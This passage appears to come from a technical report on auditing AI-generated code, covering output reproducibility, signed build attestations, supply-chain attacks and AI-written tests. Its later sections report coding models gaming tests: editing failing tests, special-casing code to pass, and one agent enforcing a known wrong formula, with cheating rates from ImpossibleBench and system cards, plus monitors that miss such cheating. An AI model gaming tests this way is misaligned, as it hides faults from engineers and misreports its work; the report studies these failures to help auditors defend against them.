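Some of the differences affected whether the programs worked. All 50 of Mistral Medium's Python programs were correct, but only 31 of its 50 programs compiled in Rust, which has a much stricter compiler. Opus 4.6 produced six different versions in ten Rust runs, and all of them passed their tests, so Jacopin called that variation purely cosmetic. As with the valve rule, the tests support this only for the inputs tested.

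Larger tasks leave more room for variation. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports seven runs of Opus 4.6 with identical settings. The resulting programs had 10 to 17 files and roughly 790 to 1,320 lines, and the visual styling code ranged from 41 to 626 lines. In six runs of the next version, Opus 4.7, the styling code ranged from 273 to 395 lines. The setting that developers normally use to make runs more repeatable was unavailable or discouraged on these models, so customers using them may not be able to get results as repeatable as the temperature-zero results above.

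Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect on a much larger scale in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), running six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on 500 real programming tasks. Repeated runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, according to the summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

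A hypothetical calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose that at every token there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a repeated run diverges from the original. The chance that *n* tokens all match is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≈ e^(−n/10,000).

The chance that a repeat produces exactly the same code is 99.8% for the 20-token valve function and about 82% for a file of 2,000 tokens. For an agent's session of 100,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000, so an auditor could repeat the session for years without seeing the original code again.

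Real outputs diverge less evenly than this. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

### Making models repeatable

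Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that the order of addition stays the same for any batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds to process 1,000 requests to a smaller model, compared with 26 for the standard software, and some improvement brought that down to 42. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added similar repeatable modes.

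Later work has tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output can force a whole batch onto the slower operations and cut the server's output by 56%. It suggested that this is one reason companies use such modes mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast operations, since most of them already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch keeps the same shape. To keep the shape constant, CoRun pads incomplete batches.

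The repeatable modes also don't always give repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that vLLM and SGLang computed for the same text under different conditions. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations matched every time. With a Gemma model, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test. One test compared the scores a model computed while writing a reply with those it computed when reading the same reply back, and for Gemma between 3 and 192 of 384 comparisons matched exactly. A mismatch in the last digit often leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug.

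They then built a system, Vosti, with a mathematical proof that the same prompt and the same random starting point give the same scores, whatever else the server is doing. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti ran faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's repeatable mode and both programs' standard modes. The guarantee holds only for a fixed model on a fixed installation, so it lapses if the operator changes the hardware. A system that meets the guarantee can still give the same wrong answer every time.

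The main benefit for an audit is that the auditor can replay a session log. The auditor sends the model each recorded prompt and the recorded output of every command, then compares the new replies with the stored ones. The commands don't have to run again. If the replies match, nobody edited them afterwards, and the model named in the log very probably wrote them. The auditor needs access to the model, so replay suits companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, or vendors willing to cooperate. Like a chain of fingerprints, replay can't reveal a session that the company left out, so an engineer could run the same prompt twenty times with different random starting points and keep only the log of the run that looked best.

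### The specification or the code as the record

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that code is disposable if a model can write it again at any time, so engineers should review the specification instead of treating the code as the authority. In its largest example, a team of three to seven engineers built a million-line codebase in five months with OpenAI's agent Codex, and treats a folder of documents as the reference. This approach is attractive because a reviewer can carefully read two pages about a valve, but not 300,000 lines of code.

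*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the strictest version, in which people edit only the specification and a tool generates all of the code. Some engineers already work this way in Simulink, for instance, where they draw a control system as a diagram and a tool turns it into certified code for the device. The paper argues that the code and specification then can't drift apart, provided the engineers can trust the generator.

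A language model doesn't yet meet that condition. The parts of a Simulink diagram have defined meanings, but an English sentence leaves gaps for the model to fill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that these gaps come back in unpredictable forms whenever a model regenerates the code. For example, if the valve's sensor sends no reading, this month's code might close the valve and next month's might leave it open, even though nobody has changed the specification.

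*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* argues that if an agent can regenerate itself from its specification, then correctness lies in the specification. But Thompson's compiler could also regenerate itself from clean source code, and it passed on its hidden rules every time. Wheeler's method couldn't show whether an agent does the same, because even two models without hidden rules would write different code from the same specification, and the comparison would fail.

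For critical software, it is better to keep the generated code, audit it and build the program reproducibly from it. Reviews, test results and years of failure-free service are evidence about one particular version of the code, and they lose most of their value when a model writes another. The audit still needs the specification as its standard. Regenerating code freely makes sense where mistakes do little harm, and it will become more reasonable elsewhere as tests and proofs determine more of the program's behaviour in advance. Until then, a supplier that regenerates its controller with a newer model should have the result audited as a new program.

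### Signed statements in place of repetition

When nobody can repeat a step, an auditor has to rely on someone who observed it. An attestation is a signed statement that a named step happened to a named artefact. For the valve, a build platform might use its private key to sign a statement that it built the program with a certain fingerprint from commit 4be19c, using the supplier's release workflow. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The auditor then computes the fingerprint of the program in the controller, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks that the platform and the repository are the expected ones.

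The value of this depends on who could have influenced the statement, and SLSA uses levels to grade that. Version 1.2 has one set of levels for builds and another for source code.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | none | none |
| Build 1 | a record of how the producer built the program | honest mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | a hosted platform creates and signs the record | tampering after the build |
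| Build 3 | the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | a version control system | confusion over which version is which |
| Source 2 | a permanent history, with a signed record of each change made at the time | rewritten history |
| Source 3 | the hosting system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules | changes that skip those rules |

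A fourth source level adds review by two people. If the water company requires tests to pass before a merge but switches that rule off for an afternoon, it must restart the rule's unbroken record under SLSA's *Source* requirements. No level covers the quality of the code. Each build level applies to a program but not to the libraries inside it, so a Build 3 controller can contain a sensor library with no record.

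SLSA defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and doesn't trace anything further back. By that definition, code that an agent wrote and nobody has read isn't source, so the chain of evidence has no proper starting point. The signed record of a change, like the name on a commit, may also identify the engineer when an agent did the work.

An attestation could in principle also cover the earlier step of generating the code, by stating which model gave which reply to which prompt. The build levels suggest judging such a statement by where it is signed. If the harness signs it on the engineer's laptop, it is only slightly more reliable than an unsigned note, because the engineer controls the laptop and can access the key. A statement signed on the vendor's server would be stronger, since the vendor observes which model answered and has less reason to lie. Even the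 vendor's statement would show only where the code came from, not whether it is correct.

### Valid signatures on malicious programs

In May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). All 84 versions carried valid attestations naming the correct repository and release workflow.

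According to SLSA's (2026) analysis, the attackers began with a pull request from outside the project. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's own privileges, and the code planted altered files in a cache, a store of ready-made components that different builds share. When the real release workflow later loaded the cache, the planted code took the workflow's temporary credentials from the machine's memory and used them to publish. The attackers hadn't forged anything, and the platform accurately recorded which pipeline ran, but it had no way to record that the pipeline was running the attackers' code.

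SLSA's analysis puts the packages' attestations at Build 2, not Build 3 as several news reports said, because the platform let one build alter another's cache and let the build reach the signing credentials, both of which Build 3 forbids. The two workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure because a test caught a problem, but the packages were already out. An alert for anything published by a failed run could have shortened the exposure by hours.

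Independent rebuilding would also have helped. The malicious code came from the cache, not from TanStack's source, so if the builds were reproducible, rebuilding the same commit on a clean machine would have produced packages that differed from the published ones.

Rebuilding would not have detected an attack on Red Hat three weeks later. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that someone took over an employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious commits that bypassed code review. Red Hat's pipeline built at least 32 packages from them, again with valid attestations. Because the source itself was malicious, a rebuild on an uncompromised system would have matched the packages. Customers could have caught the attack only by also requiring evidence about the source, such as a signed record that the commit had passed through the protected branch and its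 rules.

The best-known recent case combined both weaknesses. In 2024 an engineer discovered that new releases of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, contained a backdoor into some servers. A contributor had added it after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. The harmful code was hidden in files disguised as test data, and build instructions found only in the release archive, not in the public repository, inserted it into the program. Rebuilding xz from the archive would have reproduced the harmful program exactly, but rebuilding it from the repository would have produced a different program.

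Reviewers had little reason to open those files, since test data for a compression tool is supposed to look like gibberish. Agents now write many test files, and few people read them closely. If the water company's builds are reproducible, an auditor can delete the test files, rebuild the valve program and compare its fingerprint with the original's. If the fingerprints differ, the build used something from the test files, and the auditor should find out what.

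## What a passing test shows when AI writes the tests

Most teams let a change proceed once its tests pass, although few people read the tests an agent writes. What a pass shows depends on where the expected results came from. If an agent took them from the code, the tests can repeat a mistake in the code and pass because of it.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the right result. For the valve at 6.0 bar, the oracle is the requirement that it must close. A program can generate thousands of inputs in a second, but it can't work out the right results from the inputs alone, because the right results depend on what the water company wants. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

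A language model can write a test from a requirement in plain English, which seems to solve the problem, but it can also read the code and write a test that expects whatever the code does. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, argues that what a pass means depends on what information the test's author had. The table applies this to the valve.

| Source of the expected result | What a pass shows |
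|---|---|
| The current code | The valve still behaves as it did when the agent wrote the test |
| The written requirement | The valve meets the requirement at that pressure, if the agent understood it |
| An older controller that engineers trust | The two controllers agree at that pressure |
| A general rule, such as "never crash" | The program didn't crash at that pressure |

It can be hard to tell what a test is based on. Liang and colleagues point out that if one model describes the code in a comment and another writes tests from that comment, the description still comes from the code, even though the tests appear to be based on what the software should do.

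Now suppose an agent has written the valve rule with `>` in place of `>=`, then reads its own code and writes three tests.

| Pressure | Requirement | What the code does | What the test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 bar | stay open | stays open | stay open |
| 6.0 bar | close | stays open | stay open |
| 7.0 bar | close | closes | close |

All three tests pass. If an engineer later corrects `>` to `>=`, the test at 6.0 bar fails and the pipeline blocks the correction. This is a fault-enforcing test, which passes on faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault. It is worse than no test at 6.0 bar, because an engineer who sees it may conclude that the valve is supposed to stay open at that pressure.

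Tests that an agent copies from the code can still catch later mistakes. If someone accidentally changes 6.0 to 60, the test at 7.0 bar will fail. Engineers call this regression testing. It checks that the code still behaves as it did before, even if that behavior was wrong.

### Coverage and mutation scores

Teams often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. The valve function has only one statement, so a single test at any pressure gives 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur. Tests at 5.0 and 7.0 bar produce both outcomes of the comparison, false and true, so they give 100% branch coverage.

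Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter, and it matters when a decision combines several conditions. For example, if the valve must also close when the sensor fails, the rule becomes `sensor_failed || pressure_bar > 6.0`, where `||` means "or".

| Test | Sensor failed? | Pressure | Valve closes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 5.0 bar | no |
| B | no | 7.0 bar | yes |
| C | yes | 5.0 bar | yes |

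Tests A and B alone give full branch coverage, although neither includes a failed sensor. The stricter measure requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A and B show this for the pressure, and A and C show it for the sensor. A decision with *n* conditions usually needs at least *n* + 1 tests to meet this measure. Even all three tests together leave out 6.0 bar, so the wrong comparison goes unnoticed.

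The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that a set of tests detects. A tool makes many copies of the program, changes one small thing in each, and runs the tests on every copy. It counts a fault as detected if at least one test fails. These are five changes it might make to the faulty valve rule:

| Planted change | Detected by tests at 5.0 and 7.0 bar? | Detected after adding the agent's test at 6.0 bar? |
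|---|---|---|
| `<` in place of `>` | yes | yes |
| 7.0 in place of 6.0 | yes | yes |
| 0 in place of 6.0 | yes | yes |
| the valve never closes | yes | yes |
| `>=` in place of `>` | no | yes |

The agent's test raises the mutation score from 80% to 100% by rejecting the last planted "fault", which is actually the correct rule that the water company asked for. The score rises because the tool uses the original program as its standard and counts any departure from it as a fault.

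A test triggers a fault when its input makes the program go wrong, and detects the fault only if the test also has the right expected result. The agent's test at 6.0 bar triggers the valve fault but does not detect it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues found the same gap on a large scale in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026). They had five models write programs, discarded the 59% of faulty programs that almost any test would expose, and kept the hardest fault for each task. Model-written tests chosen for high statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score triggered 33%, 39% and 32% of these faults respectively, but detected only 1–2%. The rates would be higher for ordinary faults, but most of the drop from triggering to detection came from wrong or inadequate expected results, so more inputs would not have prevented it.

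### Planted faults in 145 pull requests

A University of Luxembourg team measured how often AI-written tests enforce faults in real projects. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, used 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They proceeded as follows:

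1. They planted 60,780 small faults, one at a time, in or near the functions that the pull requests had changed.
2. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests detected.
3. They kept a remaining fault only if a model that saw the correct and the faulty function could write a test that told them apart, within eight attempts.
4. For each fault they kept, they showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.
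5. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Type of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test requiring that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required some error, so looking at such tests first may be a quick check for reviewers. But even without them, there were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as many tests enforcing faults as revealing them.

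The acceptance rule explains much of this imbalance. Existing tools accept a generated test only if it passes on the code the model was given. If that code is faulty, a fault-revealing test fails and is rejected, so every accepted test is either weak or fault-enforcing. The researchers could report fault-revealing tests only because they also kept tests that still failed after six turns, which a normal tool would have discarded. Of the tests a normal tool would have accepted, 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas enforced the fault. If a tool had shown the failing tests to an engineer, some would have revealed real faults, but far more would have been wrong.

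The results depend just as much on the choice of faults. Every test in the table was for code with a known fault that the project's own tests had missed, so the 8–17% is not the share of all AI-written tests that enforce faults. If one change in 20 contained such a fault, a 17% rate would mean that fewer than one test in a hundred enforced a fault. The planted faults were also small edits that a model could expose when it saw both versions. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the revealing tests had caught obvious, unrealistic faults, so they think the revealing rate is optimistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and newer ones may recognise more faults, but they would lose that benefit if the tool told them to revise any test that failed.

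The researchers then followed 2,480 pairs of faults and fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, replanting the same fault in each new version. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. A generated test eventually detected the fault in only seven pairs, all in pandas.

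The persistence figure mostly reflects how seldom the projects rewrote the affected lines. A test that requires a wrong result will keep requiring it until someone changes the test or the code, and nobody reviewed the tests in this simulation. The projects' own tests better indicate whether anyone would have noticed the faults. At some later pull request, they failed on 36% of the SciPy faults, but on only 6% of those in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. Faults could also accumulate. Even when the code contained as many as 24 at once, the other faults almost never made a generated test reject the fault it had been accepting.

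### Why agents' tests can still beat people's

A month later, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) appeared to find the opposite in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three coding agents to write new ones. They then planted up to 120 faults in each project and compared how many each set of tests detected.

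| Project size | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 lines | 86% | 85% | 84% | 67% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 82% | 79% | 73% | 62% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75% | 65% | 55% | 57% |

The agents did much better than people on small projects, but their lead shrank on larger ones, and Codex's disappeared. Part of the lead came from writing more tests. On the small projects, Claude Code wrote 152 tests on average, compared with 37 in the human sets. Many of the human sets were probably modest, since volunteers maintain much open-source software. The researchers note that company test suites are often more mature.

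Both studies can be right, because Pasternak's team planted the faults after the agents had written their tests, whereas the Luxembourg team planted them before. Tests that record the code's behaviour precisely will detect nearly any later change to it. But if the code is already wrong, more precise tests protect the fault more, because they treat the wrong behaviour as correct.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, tested this with real bugs instead of planted ones. They took 318 Java methods that had both a buggy and a corrected version, and had 11 models write tests from each version. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher coverage and mutation scores also detected more of the real bugs. The correlation was 0.86 for both branch coverage and mutation score, where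 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. When the models saw the buggy code, the correlation with coverage was weak. Mutation scores could not be used there because the method requires every test to pass at the start, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

One of their examples closely resembles the valve. A Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even when the program stores them in different forms. The buggy version returned false when it compared "abc" stored in two forms. A model wrote a test requiring the answer "equal" when given the corrected code, and a test requiring "not equal" when given the buggy code.

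The scores distinguished between models, but among sets of tests from the same model they were only weakly related to the number of real bugs detected, even when the code was correct. A high score is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a model to write regression tests, but it doesn't give much reason to trust a particular set of tests. The water company could sensibly use an agent's tests to catch bugs introduced by later changes to a valve controller that someone has already checked against the requirements, but passing those tests would be poor evidence that the controller was right in the first place.

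Agents sometimes write tests that require behaviour they have recognised as faulty. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 test-writing sessions by GPT-5.6 Sol and found defective expected results in 11% of them. In one session, the agent noted that a geometry library used 2πr² for the area of a circle instead of πr². It then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, instead of 4π. The agent had been told to produce a passing set of tests without changing the library, so it could not include a test with the right answer, which would have failed. It could have left the area untested or mentioned the error to the user. An audit should treat instructions like these as part of the cause of a defective test.

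### Mocks and empty tests

Many programs depend on things that are awkward to use in a test, such as a database or a pressure sensor. Developers replace each of these with a mock, a stand-in that returns whatever values the test requires. For example, a mock of the sensor's software library could always report 7.0 bar, so that a test can quickly check whether a valve closes at that pressure, without a water pipe. But if the real library reports pressure in a different unit, the test will pass even though the real valve closes at the wrong pressure.

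*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents may overuse mocks, but the difference could also reflect commit size, since larger commits are more likely to contain at least one mock, or agents working more often on code that needs them. The researchers identified agents by the credits on commits, so they probably counted some unlabelled AI work as human. They did not measure whether the tests with mocks missed more faults. An auditor can check this for a particular program by listing the parts that every test replaces with a mock, then running a few tests with the real ones. For the valve, that means running at least one test with the actual sensor library.

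A test can also be empty, meaning it passes whatever the code does. Pasternak and colleagues looked for such tests by replacing the body of every function with one that did nothing and rerunning the tests. On average, 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed, compared with 12.3% of Cursor's, 8.1% of Codex's and 10.7% of those written by people. The agents were therefore no worse than people overall.

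Some of those tests may be good. If a do-nothing version of `must_close` always returns false, the valve never closes, and a test that expects it to stay open at 5.0 bar will pass. That test is still useful alongside the one at 7.0 bar, because it would catch a valve that always closes. The method is best for producing a list of tests to read. If every test of a function still passes after someone has removed its contents, nothing is testing that function.

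### Agents that change the tests or fit the code to them

Besides writing poor tests, an agent that has to make the tests pass can evade good ones, either by editing a failing test or by writing code that handles only the cases in the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models did this. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate was its cheating rate.

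On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated in 2.9% of cases. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which did not change the test files.

The situation is artificial, but a test that enforces a fault creates a real version of it. If an engineer asks an agent to make the valve close at exactly 6.0 bar, the old test will fail on the correct code. The agent should report the conflict. If it undoes the correction to pass the test, the fault returns to the controller. If it changes the test without saying so, the controller will be correct, but nobody will have checked the agent's judgement that the test was wrong.

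Some rates from 2026 are lower, but still high. *Reward Hacking* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its own tests of the model. On a different set of impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5%, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic has released newer models since Mythos Preview.

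METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls to half. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model. OpenAI also acknowledged cases of cheating in its system card.

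Solutions can also pass tests written in good faith while breaking the requirements. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 solutions by leading models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, and found that 34.4% violated something in the task description. The share ranged from 7.6% on the oldest benchmark to 53.6% on one with very long tasks, though the latter had only 28 solutions. Many solutions overlooked a case that nobody had tested. In a more blatant violation, the task required a smaller compressed file but the test compared only the sizes, so the agent cut off the end of the file. The result passed, but no program could open it.

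### CrowdStrike's faulty checker

A pipeline can fail in the same way without AI. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update contained new detection rules for the company's Falcon program, and an automated checker called the Content Validator had approved them.

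CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch dating from February. The company had defined a new type of rule with 21 input fields, but the part of Falcon that supplied the inputs provided only 20. The tests missed this because they used a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there and worked for months.

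One of the July rules was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs, as the definition specified, so it passed the rule. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st input, which was past the end of the list, and crashed. Because Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

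The validator contained the same error as the definition it checked rules against, much as the agent's test at 6.0 bar contains the same error as the valve code. Months of successful rules were no evidence about the 21st field, because none of them had used it. CrowdStrike's remedies included testing every field with specific values, running new rules in the actual program before release, and sending updates to a few customers first. The first two measures would have exposed the mismatch, and the third would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

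### How to audit a test pipeline

An auditor can start by asking where each important expected result came from. For the test at 6.0 bar, the requirements should state what the valve does at that pressure. If they don't, the test only records current behaviour. Whoever writes the test, whether a person or a model, should preferably do so before seeing the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models detected 25% of faults when they wrote tests before the code, and about 14% when they wrote them after producing faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. The faults were selected because the benchmarks' own tests seldom exposed them, and the models were mostly small and cheap. Writing tests first helped, but the models still missed three-quarters of the faults. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues,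 deriving the expected results from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

Requirements can also guide tests of finished code. In TESTJACK, an agent split the task description into separate requirements, looked for ones that a solution might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. It kept a test only if a known correct solution passed it, and a second agent then checked that the description required the tested behaviour. The method cost roughly $9 per solution on three of the benchmarks. The main obstacle to using it is that most companies have no known correct solution. The water company could compare the new code with its old controller where behaviour should stay the same, or have an engineer calculate the right answers by hand for a few dozen pressures. Vague requirements are also a problem. When Yao and colleagues reused tests from one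 solution on others, only about half of the failures matched the verdicts of the full audit, mainly because the descriptions could be read in more than one way.

Planting faults shows whether the tests can detect mistakes, provided that someone has first checked the code against the requirements. In the Luxembourg study, the existing tests for the changed code detected 59% of the planted faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and only 16% in pandas. An auditor who checked only whether the tests passed would have missed this difference. Sixty well-chosen faults are enough for a useful result because, by the same 3/*n* rule used for hours without a failure, tests that detect all 60 probably miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. The auditor should plant faults in the pipeline's other inputs too. At CrowdStrike, a rule with a specific value in every field would have been such a test if engineers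 had run it in Falcon as well as in the validator.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests from the agent almost eliminated attempts to cheat by fitting the code to them, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. A company can avoid much of this drop in performance by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another hidden for the final decision. The hidden set gradually becomes less useful if the agent sees detailed failure messages from it and tries again. In ImpossibleBench, allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

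Making the test files read-only is a milder measure. It preserved the models' performance on ordinary tasks and stopped them from editing tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. It did not stop models from writing code that recognised the tests and treated them specially. For the valve, an auditor can check for such code by trying nearby pressures that no test uses, such as 6.1 and 6.2 bar. The agent also needs a way to report a test that seems wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

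If agents may edit tests, the pipeline should log every edit in a form that a reviewer can quickly judge. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes that can alter a test's verdict, including changes to expected results, to files of sample data or stored outputs, and to markers that tell the pipeline to skip a test. A useful log entry gives the old and new expected result, the requirement behind the change, and the name of the person who approved it. The agent's stated reason is not enough, as the EPISTEME experiment showed. An automatic reviewer can help but will miss some cheating. In ImpossibleBench, language models that monitored the sessions detected 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on tasks from real projects.

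Finally, the auditor needs to know which tests the pipeline skipped and why, and which tests are unstable, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Unstable tests were rare in the study by Pasternak and colleagues, where fewer than 0.2% of the agents' tests failed on the original code. But those projects were small and made little use of the networks and hardware that cause instability.

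Many pipelines deal with unstable tests by rerunning a failed test and accepting any pass, which can hide a real fault. Suppose a timing error makes the valve fail to close in one run out of five. A single run would block the change 20% of the time. If the pipeline allows two more attempts, it blocks the change only when all three runs fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. The log should therefore keep the result of every attempt, and a person should find out why a safety test failed before anyone accepts a later pass.

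## Independent review by people and by other AI models

A person who investigates a failed test or reads a change before it goes live helps only by noticing something the author missed. A check is independent to the degree that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the author's. The checker can be a different person or model, work from different information, or use a different method.

The most useful kind of independence depends on where the mistake came from, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the agent wrote `>` in the valve rule because the engineer typed "above 6 bar", when the original requirement was "6.0 bar or more". A model from another developer that compares the code with the same prompt will approve it. The model that wrote the code would probably reject it if given the original requirement. An engineer could also find the error without reading any code, by raising the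 pressure in a test pipe to exactly 6.0 bar and seeing that the valve stays open. But if the prompt was correct and the agent misread it, a different model might well notice the error.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose the author and the checker each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If the misses are related, their correlation *r* measures how closely. It is 0 when one person's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. For two yes-or-no events with equal probability, correlation is defined as

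r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

| Each misses | Both miss, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of faults | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% of faults | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

Correlation between the author's and checker's misses matters more as both improve. If each misses 10% of faults, a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number that both miss, compared with independent misses. If each misses 1%, the same correlation multiplies that number by about 21.

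Keeping two reviewers apart does not stop their misses from being correlated, because some faults are harder to see than others. If one fault in five is hard to see, each reviewer independently misses half of the hard faults, and neither misses any of the easier ones, then each reviewer misses 10% of all faults. Both miss 5%, which gives a correlation of 0.44.

### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a small anti-missile program from the same specification and was told not to discuss it.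 Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other people's versions.

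Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. One of their explanations was that some parts of any problem are harder than others, as in the calculation above. They limited their conclusion to this problem and did not claim that multiple versions are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs written by different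 agents and in different languages made this mistake.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other groups failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. This suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes, including those of one program that had failed over 10,000 times, but not the shared mistake when two of the three programs had it.

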